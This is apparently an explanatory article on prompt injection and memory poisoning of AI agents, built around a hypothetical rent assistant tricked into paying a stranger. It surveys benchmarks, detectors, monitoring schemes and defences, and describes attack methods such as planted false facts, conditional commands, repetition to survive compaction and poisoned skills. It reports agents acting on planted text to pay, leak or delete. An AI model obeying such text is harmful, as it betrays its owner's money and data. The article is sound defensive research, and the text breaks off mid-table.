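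According to Riley, Microsoft now gives each agent a risk score that rises when its behaviour drifts from what the user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the agent may first lose write access but keep read access. Microsoft can also require a person to approve the agent's more consequential actions, and can isolate or stop the agent if the score gets high enough. The monitoring runs outside the agent's sandbox, so a compromised agent can't switch it off.

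This should work well against an agent that suddenly reads thousands of files at night. The rent theft is harder to detect, because the assistant pays the usual amount at the usual time, gives rent as the purpose, and changes only the account number. Suppose that one new payee in a thousand is fraudulent, and that a monitor flags 90 per cent of the frauds and 5 per cent of the honest changes. Out of 100,000 new payees, it would flag 90 frauds and 4,995 honest changes. Fewer than two in a hundred alarms would be real, and somebody would have to check every one.

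Microsoft's answer to the workload is a team of "Guardian Agents" that investigate when a score changes and can contain an agent on their own, under rules that people set. Nadella warned that a company that uses one opaque model to watch another can end up with "nested black boxes". His warning would also apply to the Guardian Agents, to the extent that they depend on a model's judgment. His emergency brake also has to be quick, because a bank transfer may be complete before anyone uses it.

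The rent assistant resembles a human insider who has been deceived. A clerk in an accounts department can fall for the same email and pay the same stranger, and the company's access controls will allow it. The assistant is less like a dishonest clerk, because it has no plan to steal that the threat of dismissal or prosecution might deter. Clerks also vary in what they notice, whereas thousands of owners may use the same model, so a message that fools one assistant has a fair chance of fooling many.

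Riley reports that Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, wants future controls to explain why an agent acts. In the rent theft, such a control would trace the account number back to the stranger's message, which is the aim of provenance tracking.

### How a break-in differs

In a break-in, the attacker gets a credential or finds a flaw that makes one unnecessary, then acts directly. Suppose a thief steals the owner's banking password and sends himself $1,400. The owner loses the same amount as in the rent theft, but almost everything the bank and the owner do next is different.

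| | Break-in with a stolen credential | Double-agent attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker holds | A working password, key or token | Only a way to put text where the agent will read it |
| What the logs show | Requests from the attacker, often from a new device or place | Requests from the usual agent, within its permissions |
| What revoking the credential achieves | It shuts the attacker out, unless they have created another way in | It stops the agent from acting, but the planted text can work again once the agent has a new credential |
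| What must be cleaned | Passwords and keys, and any accounts or software the attacker left behind | The planted text, and every note or summary that contains its content |

The differences in the logs are a matter of degree. A careful thief can imitate the owner's habits, and an agent that follows planted text may do something very strange. The stranger's email may appear in the agent's transcript but never in the bank's log, so an investigator who looks only at the bank's log might conclude that the owner paid the wrong person.

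Revoking the token is still sensible in a double-agent attack, because it prevents further payments while the owner finds out what happened. But issuing a new token is not enough. If the assistant has saved the stranger's number as the landlord's, it will send next month's rent to the stranger too.

### Attacks that combine the two

An attacker can use a break-in to plant the text for a double-agent attack. Suppose someone steals the password to the server that stores the assistant's memory and changes the landlord's account number in a note. Getting into the server is a break-in. The payment that follows is a double-agent attack under the five conditions, because the attacker has no bank token and hasn't changed the agent's code or model. Wang and colleagues would exclude this case because they rule out tampering with the agent's computer. The owner has to both change the server's password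 and correct the note. If the attacker rewrites the agent's program while on the server, the definition no longer covers what the program then does.

A double-agent attack can also come first and lead to a break-in. Planted text might cause an assistant to email one of its owner's passwords to the attacker, who later logs in with it. Sending the password is a double-agent attack, since the assistant uses its own permission to send email. The login is a break-in, and changing the password ends it. But if the planted text is still in the assistant's memory, the assistant may send out the new password too. Keeping credentials in a vault, outside the assistant's context, prevents this.

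Credentials can remain in an agent's memory for a long time even without an attacker. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that sees an administrator's credentials while fixing a database and uses them four days later for an unrelated job. They note that current tests usually clear an agent's memory between tasks, so this behaviour does not show up.

An attacker may also tamper with a tool. In another of their examples, a shopping agent places a correct order, but the compromised ordering tool sends the goods to the attacker and returns a false confirmation. If the stranger tampered with the rent assistant's payment tool in this way, the assistant's transcript would show the landlord's account, but the bank's record would show the stranger's. If the stranger misled the assistant by email instead, both would show the stranger's account.

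## How it differs from a one-off prompt injection

Prompt injections and double-agent attacks both start with planted text, and they overlap a good deal. If text on a web page makes the rent assistant answer in rhyme, that is a prompt injection but not a double-agent attack, because the owner has lost nothing. If the text makes the assistant send $1,400 to a stranger, it is both, even if the attack is over within a minute. The two differ more when the assistant saves the planted text and reads it again weeks later, or when the text contains no order.

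### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation, as the tenant did when she persuaded the letting company's agent to waive her fees. In an indirect one, the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, because the text is in a web page, email or other material that the agent will read while working for somebody else. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, described indirect attacks on real applications built on language models.

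Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe both kinds in one notation, which also covers memory poisoning. They write the agent's context at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the user's prompt, $d_t$ is data from outside, $k$ is fixed knowledge and $h_t$ is the stored history. An attacker who adds text to $p_t$ carries out a direct injection, and one who adds it to $d_t$ an indirect injection. Adding it to $h_t$ is what they call memory injection.

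Researchers tried a one-off injection on ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They gave an agent an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet, then asked it in a reply to send them 0.001 ether. The agent paid, first in test currency and then in real money. They blocked this attack by wrapping replies in tags that marked them as data and telling the model not to follow instructions inside the tags.

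### What changes when the agent remembers

ElizaOS also keeps its conversation history in a database that its users and apps share. Patlan and colleagues found that the defence they had used on X failed against an attack through this history. They sent an agent a Discord message containing invented records of earlier exchanges, in the format ElizaOS uses for real ones, followed by a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's wallet.

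The request on X could work only while it was in the agent's context. The invented records stayed in the database after the session ended and came back with later requests, and restarting the agent wouldn't have removed them.

The harm also came later than the attack. The odd message and an answer about flowers appeared on Discord, while the payment to the wrong wallet followed an ordinary request on X, so someone watching only one platform would not have seen the whole attack. If the rent assistant saves the stranger's account number in March and uses it in April, an investigator who reads only April's session will not find the email. Tests can miss the attack for the same reason. Dash and colleagues point out that AgentDojo and a similar test, InjecAgent, plant text and measure its effect within a single session, so they can't detect a note that causes harm in the next one.

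One successful write is enough, whereas the attacker behind a one-off injection has to get the text into the context every time. Suppose that each email from the stranger has a 5 per cent chance of getting the false number into the assistant's memory. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty emails succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

After that, the stranger doesn't need to send any more messages. The note still has to be in the context when the owner asks for a payment, which doesn't always happen. If the payment is rent, the real landlord will complain within weeks, which limits the loss. A note that caused the assistant to copy confidential documents to an outsider might go unnoticed for much longer.

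Finally, the planted text may be a false fact with no instruction. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a document about a computer network describes entering login details on an outside website as standard procedure, and the agent saves this as network policy. The stranger's email works the same way, so it isn't a prompt injection if that term requires making the model follow the attacker instead of its owner.

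This last difference doesn't depend on memory. A false account number can do its harm at once, and an attacker can also get an agent to save a plain order. The two distinctions give four cases:

| | Harm in the same conversation | Harm in a later conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The text gives an order | The agent on X pays someone who asks for money in a reply | An agent saves a rule to redirect every transfer, and follows it the next time a user sends money |
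| The text states a falsehood | The rent assistant pays the account in the stranger's email | The rent assistant saves that account as the landlord's, and pays it next month |

### How MITRE and OWASP classify these attacks

The American nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attacks that manipulate an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently. The change carries over into future sessions in the *Memory* branch and lasts for the rest of one conversation in the *Thread* branch. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the general entry and the *Memory* branch, which were among 14 additions about agents.

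The thread branch covers context poisoning that never reaches long-term memory. Suppose the assistant reads the stranger's email on Monday while looking for a plumber's invoice, and on Thursday, in the same conversation, the owner asks it to pay the rent. The assistant has saved nothing to memory, but the email is still in its context and can mislead it. As in a stored attack, the model has difficulty separating data from instructions. But the attack does not persist beyond the conversation, because a new one would start without the email.

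The boundary between the branches is blurry. MITRE notes that one thread can continue over several sessions. It also notes that in a Slack channel with many participants, one person's message can change how the agent treats the others. Compaction can also turn a thread problem into a memory problem if the agent saves notes before it summarises the conversation, as OpenClaw does.

ATLAS also groups techniques by the attacker's goal. An unofficial copy, insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, lists the technique under persistence. MITRE's *Persistence* defines this as keeping access to a system across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. A poisoned rent assistant fits this definition because it could keep paying the stranger after the bank issued it a new token.

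Another MITRE ATLAS entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covers malicious content that an attacker leaves where an agent's tools will retrieve it. It lists false or misleading information separately from prompt injections. The stranger's email in the owner's inbox would fit this entry even if the assistant never saved the number.

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its top-ten lists of security risks, divides the subject between two lists. The one it released for agentic applications in December 2025 includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as its sixth entry (OWASP, 2025). *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), by a co-lead of that entry, explains the entry's purpose through a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. If a user approved the installation of a malicious software package, the attacker's text could reach the agent's memory and influence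 its behaviour across projects and reboots. The co-lead calls this "persistent prompt injection" but also says it was "not just another prompt injection story", because the agent kept trusting the text.

OWASP's other list covers applications built on language models, and its latest edition includes mappings to both the agentic list and ATLAS, according to OWASP (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that prompt injection kept first place and now covers injections that persist in memory. A stored injection can belong on both lists, because this one applies when a model is one component of an application and the agentic list applies when the model acts with its own tools and memory.

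Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top ten mainly because of experts' votes, not recorded attacks. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on those figures alone. OWASP attributes the low count to good defences. Another possible reason is that victims don't connect a loss with an email their agent read weeks earlier.

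### Is it only a delayed prompt injection?

A sceptic could take all this as evidence that memory poisoning is an ordinary prompt injection with a delay. MITRE describes direct and indirect prompt injection as the ways an attacker gets text into an agent's memory. The notation of Patlan and colleagues makes the same point. When the attacker has no access to the database, they write the poisoned context as

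$$c^* = (p_t, d_t, k, h_{t-1} \oplus c^*_{t-1})$$

which means that the manipulated context of one step, $c^*_{t-1}$, has become part of the history that the agent reads at the next.

Both attacks also work because a model can't reliably separate data from instructions. Dash and colleagues add that when text from several sources shares a context, the model can't reliably tell which source a statement came from. Saving a statement to memory makes its source even harder to identify if the note doesn't record who wrote the original.

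But if the delay were the only difference, the same text should work about as well from memory as it does on arrival. Patlan and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, built a test called CrAIBench that allows roughly this comparison. It extends AgentDojo with simulated cryptocurrency services, where agents transfer money, trade, and vote in organisations run by token holders. It has 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks, and 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. For the prompt injections, they put the attacker's text in data that the agent's tools returned. For the memory injections, they turned off the prompt injections and put the same core text in a summary of past plans and actions, which the model received with the user's request. An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

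In the multi-step tasks, memory injection worked better than prompt injection on all four models tested: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Stronger models resisted both attacks better, but the gap between the attacks widened. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, prompt injection almost never worked, while memory injection succeeded 55.1 per cent of the time. Newer models have since superseded all four, so this figure is not an estimate for today's agents. The gap is more informative because it widened as the models improved.

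Two features of the design probably make the gap look larger than it would be in practice. The researchers put the false memories directly in front of the model, so the 55.1 per cent success rate leaves out attacks that would fail because the agent never saved or retrieved the text. If only one planted text in five got that far, the success rate for the whole attack would be about 11 per cent. The prompt injections also came wrapped in an urgent message that addressed the model and mentioned the user by name, while a neutral sentence about past tasks introduced the memories. The urgent wrapper was the most effective one in AgentDojo's own tests, but a newer model may more easily recognise it as an attack.

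Warning the models about harmful instructions, or telling them to ask the user before any financial transaction, greatly reduced prompt injection but helped much less against memory injection, especially where the false memories were most persuasive. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a Princeton article about the research, d'Oleire Uquillas explains that asking for confirmation didn't help much because the agent asked for permission with the attacker's address already filled in.

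Additional training worked better. Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 3,000 ordinary examples and 2,199 blockchain requests to which they had added poisoned memories. The success rate of 121 single-step attacks fell from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent, and the model completed the user's task correctly in 85.1 per cent of cases under attack, up from 44.6 per cent. Training can therefore teach models to disregard some of what is in their memory. But the test tasks were short and in the same field as the training examples, and d'Oleire Uquillas considers it unclear whether the training would work in more complex situations.

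Poisoned text usually enters an agent's memory the same way as a one-off prompt injection and exploits the same weakness. But text in memory looks like part of the agent's own past, and the models tested in CrAIBench treated it as more reliable for that reason. The text may also change before the agent uses it. An assistant that received a malicious email in March may by April be reading a one-line note that it wrote itself, with none of the odd phrasing that might have made the email look suspicious.

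### What a filter can catch

A defender who worries only about one-off injections can check text as it arrives and start a new session if something gets through. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on text meant for an agent's memory, measuring how many attacks each one caught and how often it flagged harmless text. They then retrained or adapted all of them except DataFilter, using examples of memory poisoning.

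The researchers also sorted the attacks by how recognisable they were. Strong-signal attacks contain something a filter could look for, such as a command to remember something, one that takes effect when the user agrees to something, or a claim repeated many times. Weak-signal attacks look like ordinary content. They include plausible false facts, invented records of past successes, and tasks that lead the agent to save a harmful procedure.

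| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, adapted | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, adapted | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
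| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as the judge, did best, catching 84.44 per cent of the strong-signal attacks but only 42.50 per cent of the weak-signal ones. DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as it flagged attacks. In daily use, an assistant with PromptArmor would hold back about one in every 100 honest emails, and an assistant with the original CommandSans would hold back about 45.

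Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural because adapting the detectors brought no meaningful improvement, but their results do include some gains. After adaptation, CommandSans caught more attacks and raised far fewer false alarms. PIGuard more than doubled its success against weak-signal attacks, although it became slightly worse at catching strong-signal ones. Still, no detector caught half of the weak-signal attacks. The stranger's email in particular is likely to be hard to detect, since an honest notice that the landlord has changed banks could use exactly the same words.

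Starting a new session doesn't remove an injection that has been saved to memory, but the defender can inspect text both when the agent saves it and when the agent reads it back. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that sits between an agent and its memory and runs each read and write through a series of detectors and a written policy. A detector that checks only the wording can still miss a plausible lie. A policy could block the agent from saving payment details that came from an outsider's email, but the agent would have to track their source, and Dash and colleagues found no robust way to do this in current systems.

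## How planted text enters memory and returns in a later session

For an email sent in March to misdirect April's rent, the assistant has to save something from it, the note has to contain the false account number, and the note has to be in the context when the owner asks for the April payment. Dash and colleagues describe the parts of an agent involved in these steps as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, W, R)$$

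Here $S$ is the agent's long-term memory. The write function $W$ turns the context into an update to $S$. The retrieval function $R$ takes a query, such as the owner's request to pay the rent, and returns some of the stored entries. The stranger can't run $W$ or $R$ or read $S$. He controls only a few lines of the text that $W$ works on.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an attack can still work after the assistant rewords the planted text, but that rewording can also remove a detail the attack needs. Suppose the planted text says that the user's landlord has changed banks and gives a stranger's account number. If the assistant saved only that the landlord had changed banks, that note alone wouldn't lead it to send the stranger any money.

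### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what starts a write and what decides its content.

The simplest way to add something to an agent's memory is an explicit instruction, as when an owner tells the assistant to remember that the rent is due on the first. The instruction triggers the save and supplies the content, which the agent stores as given. Because a model can't reliably tell an owner's instruction from one in an email, outsiders can use this method too, and it gives them the most control over what the note contains.

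Many agents also have a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, so anything they read can be written to memory if the model judges it worth keeping. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, part of the documentation for the Hermes agent, lists preferences, corrections, conventions and completed work among the things Hermes saves without being asked. A landlord's new account number is the kind of detail such a policy is meant to save.

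The third channel is compaction, which writes to memory when the context fills up or the session ends. The compaction prompt and the summarising model determine what is kept. Models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can repeat a claim in several places, in different words, to get it into the summary.

Finally, an agent may turn a finished task into a procedure that it can reuse. It does this when it notices, for example, that a new sequence of steps succeeded or that it recovered from an error, and it decides which steps to record. Hermes does some of this in a background review after it has answered the user. In one case in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), the review wrote six items, five of them unsafe. One was a setup procedure that captured details of the computing environment and sent them out. In a new session, Hermes reused unsafe procedures in all three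 of its ordinary tasks, completing each one usefully but also causing harm.

### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues attribute the success of attacks through these channels to nine weaknesses at three levels.

| Level | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | The model can't reliably tell which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
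| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | Standing policy |
| Prompt | The compaction prompt ignores whether a source is trusted | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks an entry before the agent stores it | All except procedures |
| System | Text from every source shares one context | All except procedures |
| System | Outsiders can influence when compaction happens | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a new procedure before the agent stores it | Procedures |
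| System | Self-improvement builds on a planted step | Procedures |

The vague policy matters most for the rent theft. In the version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined, the policy was, in effect, to save relevant or important information. The stranger's account number seems to be both, so a model that followed the policy perfectly would save it.

A check before storage could catch some of what the model misses. Nous Research says Hermes now scans new entries for signs of prompt injection and credential theft, but an account number in a plain sentence shows neither. Owners can also require their approval before Hermes saves anything, though this setting is off by default.

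Long documents fill the context faster, so an attacker can pad a document to the length that triggers compaction while the planted text is still in the context.

The last weakness can make a planted step harder to remove over time. Suppose the assistant's procedure for paying the rent includes a planted step that emails the owner's bank statement to a false "accounts department". The following month, the email goes out and the rent reaches the landlord. The self-improvement process treats steps that ran without an error as validated and builds the next version of the procedure around them. A later version might wait for a reply from the "accounts department" before paying, so deleting the planted step would stop the rent payment. The owner sees the rent paid on time every month and has no reason to correct the procedure.

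Dash and colleagues infer this from how Hermes works. Their benchmark doesn't measure it, because each test has only one later session.

### What MPBench found

The benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attack cases. Five kinds of attack have 600 cases each, and the sixth, which tries to plant a step in a procedure, has 240. Of the two agents, only Hermes can create procedures by itself. The researchers ran both agents on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with default prompts and memory settings.

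Each case begins with an ordinary task on material that contains planted text, such as summarising a document. After the session, another language model, the judge, compares the agent's memory with the instruction the attacker wanted to store. It counts the instruction as stored if an entry has the same meaning, even in different words. The researchers then start a new session with a related request, and the judge decides whether the agent's actions or answer reflect the planted instruction. The researchers checked a random sample of the judge's decisions by hand and found that they agreed with human judgments.

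This second rate covers only the cases in which the write succeeded, so multiplying the two rates gives the chance that the whole attack works. One kind of attack, the conditional command, tells the agent to save something once the user agrees to a question. For this attack, the chances are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{OpenClaw:}\quad & 0.6789 \times 0.1379 \approx 0.09\\
\text{Hermes:}\quad & 0.76 \times 0.9276 \approx 0.70
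\end{aligned}
$$

The table gives the same calculation for every kind of attack, in per cent.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Later effect, if written | Whole attack | Hermes: written | Later effect, if written | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
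| Plausible false fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Planted step in a procedure | – | – | – | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
| Average | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

The stranger's email is most like a plausible false fact. At these rates, he would need about 200 attempts per success against OpenClaw and about four against Hermes.

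OpenClaw saved conditional commands far more often than explicit ones. This may be because a conditional command is saved after the user says "yes", so it looks as if the user authorised it.

### Why Hermes did worse

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how each agent writes and loads memory. Hermes's policy is to save more freely, which most helps attacks that contain no command. They also cite a 2,200-character memory limit, which they describe as a low threshold for compaction. Hermes places saved notes in the system prompt at the start of every later session, so it doesn't need to search for them. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw reads a stored note only when the model calls the search tool.

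The makers' current documentation doesn't fully fit either half of this explanation, though it covers later versions than the ones tested. Hermes limits one memory file to 2,200 characters. A write that would exceed the limit fails, and the agent has to shorten or delete entries before trying again. OpenClaw loads its main memory file at the start of a session and needs a search only for older notes. It now also excludes files it has recorded as untrusted from this automatic loading, so its rates may have changed since the test.

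A planted note in OpenClaw could fail because the agent never loaded it, or because the model read it and ignored it. MPBench's second rate counts both failures together. Results in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that loading matters a good deal. In one example, an outside note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers then remove the note and ask for a routine summary in a new session. For OpenClaw, they copied the memory files into a fresh workspace and switched off memory search. Once OpenClaw had retained a planted rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 75 to 76 per cent of later tasks, compared with MPBench's average of 17.40 per cent.

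The difference probably has other causes besides loading. The researchers used different models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made the rule look more legitimate. Across OpenClaw and Claude Code, in about 56 per cent of the later tasks, the agent completed the work with the attacker's choice in it and showed no odd behaviour. An owner who checked only that the expense summary was finished would not have noticed the problem.

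MPBench's design also limits how far its rates apply elsewhere. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers labelled the planted text as external data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetches its own email may get no such warning, so it could be easier to fool. But every later request was on the same subject as the planted note, which favours the attacker. The benchmark also uses only one model, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to that model.

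### Other models and other memories

How often an agent saves planted text to memory depends heavily on the model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents such as news articles, legal filings and code could make six models save false memories about their users. When the false memories were meant to influence the agent's later actions and the model controlled its own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5 per cent of them and GPT-5.4 saved 97 per cent. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

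The rates also depend on the attack and on the software around the model, so a single percentage for a model is hard to interpret without knowing both. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, worked on GPT-5.4 only 3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

Saved memories mattered mainly when the user's next request was related to them. In the tests of agents' actions, a separate memory manager retrieved the false memory for 94 to 98 per cent of related requests and 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. The whole attack succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related cases, depending on the model, and in at most 5 per cent of unrelated ones. For example, a false account number for the landlord would probably be retrieved when the user mentions the rent.

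Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They planted text once, in the result of a tool call, and followed the agent through its later tasks. Four of the systems stored some form of the text in at least 97 per cent of runs. Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, did so in 61 per cent.

Later results varied much more between memory systems. A-MEM, which searches stored notes from past sessions, returned the planted text in 90 per cent of later tasks. Graphiti, which turns sessions into a network of short facts, returned it in 33 per cent. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 21 per cent of later tasks with A-MEM and 8 per cent with Graphiti. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only facts that didn't include it.

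Yang and colleagues also measured how agents copy planted text into new memories. When an agent acts on the text, the record of that session also goes into memory and may repeat the attacker's instruction. In A-MEM, about 40 per cent of the later tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one such copy, often along with the original. Several notes repeating a false instruction can make it look like an established practice. If the rent assistant paid the stranger in April and saved the payment as a success, in May it would have two notes supporting the false number, and deleting only the first would leave the second in place.

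A full memory gives some protection. When the researchers first loaded each system with around 50 sessions of harmless conversation, all five retrieved the planted text less often. With Letta, which keeps a small core memory in the context at all times, the attack no longer affected any later task. With Memora, it affected only 5 per cent of later tasks, but 45 per cent of runs included at least one affected task. That may be enough for an attacker who needs to misdirect only one large payment.

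### Poisoning through email and calendar invites

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack much like the rent theft. In one example, the agent receives an email giving a new address for a colleague. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

The researchers adapted five memory agents (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) to work as office assistants and ran each on four models. Each agent first processed a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. In each of 16 scenarios, repeated five times, they then sent the agent planted text by email or calendar invite and followed it with an ordinary request.

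The agents stored the planted text about 98 per cent of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60 per cent of the time once they had retrieved it. The storage rate is much higher than OpenClaw's in MPBench, but the two rates can't be compared fairly. Most of these agents save something from every interaction by design, so the attacker doesn't have to find a way to make them save an email.

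ExpeL was the hardest to mislead, with rates between 28 and 63 per cent depending on the model. It stores past sequences of actions as examples, and Torres and colleagues think it gives an example less weight than a stated fact.

Polite wording helped the attack pass as ordinary correspondence. PromptArmor was the best detector in the comparison by Dash and colleagues. Running on GPT-5.4 mini, it caught 85 per cent of the emails written as commands, but only 6 per cent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

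Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, which checks notes both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. The check on saving comes in three versions. The most lenient asks a language model whether the information will be useful. The middle version has the model give each note four scores between 0 and 1, which ordinary code then combines:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o)$$

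Here $u$ is the note's likely usefulness, $r$ is how reliable the information seems, $t$ is the type of content and $o$ is how trustworthy its origin is. The agent saves the note if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

This formula guards against outsiders' instructions much better than against their false information, as the stranger's email shows. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, and contact details have a type score of 0.1. If the judge rates the account number as essential but completely unreliable, $U = 0.6$ and $V = 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, so the agent saves it. An instruction from the same sender would have a type score of 1, giving $V = 0.8$, and the agent would reject it. A plain fact has a type score of 0, so $V$ is zero whoever sent it. In the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this version still let in 70 to 84 per cent of the politely worded attacks.

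The strictest version uses a seven-point checklist, rejects any note that could redirect messages or leak information, and has a second model look for signs that the first was manipulated. It let in about 15 per cent of the attacks with three of the four models, but 77 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Adding the check on retrieval brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12 per cent on average for the three larger models and to 20 per cent for Llama.

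The researchers measured how much usefulness the agents lost by asking them about the simulated week and giving them tasks based on it. They scored how closely the agents' answers matched the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. With A-Mem, the score generally fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the strictest version or the retrieval check. Llama's score fell more because it also blocked legitimate notes. ExpeL tended to do worse as the rules got stricter.

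The retrieval check drops notes from untrusted outsiders that make unverifiable claims, and notes that contradict trusted information. An honest email about the landlord's new bank could be dropped for both reasons, and the assistant would then keep paying the old account. An average over a week of office email may understate this kind of harm in the cases where an attack is most likely.

Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and did not test attackers who know about the defence. Such attackers can be much more successful. Pulipaka and colleagues used automatically refined instructions to warn Kimi K2.6 against saving memories from outside documents, and the model saved 6.2 per cent of the false memories about behaviour and preferences. After they tuned the attack against those instructions, the model saved 64.6 per cent.

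## What agents do once their stored files are poisoned

Torres and colleagues tested their office assistants on a simulated working week, whereas Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, used a live agent. Wang, Tu and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini, connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files, and then poisoned what it keeps between sessions. To avoid real damage, they ran Stripe in test mode, so no money moved, and directed every email to an address they controlled.

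Six of the 12 hand-written scenarios involve leaking private data, such as the owner's passport scan, psychiatric notes or the keys to online services. The other six involve damage that is hard to undo, such as refunding customers, permanently deleting email, or ending a contract in the owner's name.

### Knowledge, identity and capability

The researchers sort what OpenClaw stores into knowledge, identity and capability. Knowledge is what the agent has learned, such as the owner's habits, and is stored in its long-term memory file. Identity covers the files that describe the agent's character, its rules and the owner's profile, including the contacts and addresses the owner trusts. Capability is the agent's skills, each with written instructions and sometimes a program. For the rent assistant, the landlord's account number would be knowledge, a line naming the landlord's bookkeeper as a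 trusted contact would be identity, and a downloaded skill for paying bills would be capability.

Each attack has two phases. In the injection phase, the planted text or skill gets into the agent's files. In the trigger phase, an ordinary-sounding request arrives in a new session, and the researchers check whether the agent takes the harmful action. One group of knowledge attacks instead plants the text earlier in the same conversation as the request, without saving it to a file.

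Each model was tested on 88 cases: 12 with no poisoning, 24 with poisoned knowledge, 26 with poisoned identity and 26 with poisoned skills. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| What was poisoned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 24.6 |
| Knowledge | 89.2 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 44.2 | 74.4 |
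| Identity | 85.4 | 75.4 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| Capability | 88.5 | 71.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 68.3 |

Even without poisoning, the agents carried out about a quarter of the risky requests without asking. Poisoning raised that share by 40 to 50 percentage points.

### Saving the text and acting on it

An attack can fail because the agent refuses to save the text, or because it saves the text but later doesn't act on it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers ran extra tests, putting the planted text directly into the memory and identity files. The next table shows how often the agent saved the text, and then how often it acted on text that was already there. The columns for conversations and skills have only the second figure, because sending a message or installing a skill always delivers the text.

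| Model | Long-term memory | Same conversation | Identity files | Skill: written instructions | Skill: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0 / 98.3 | 80.0 | 89.2 / 93.1 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3 / 100.0 | 76.7 | 85.4 / 91.5 | 40.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 / 85.0 | 83.3 | 96.2 / 76.2 | 35.0 | 77.1 |
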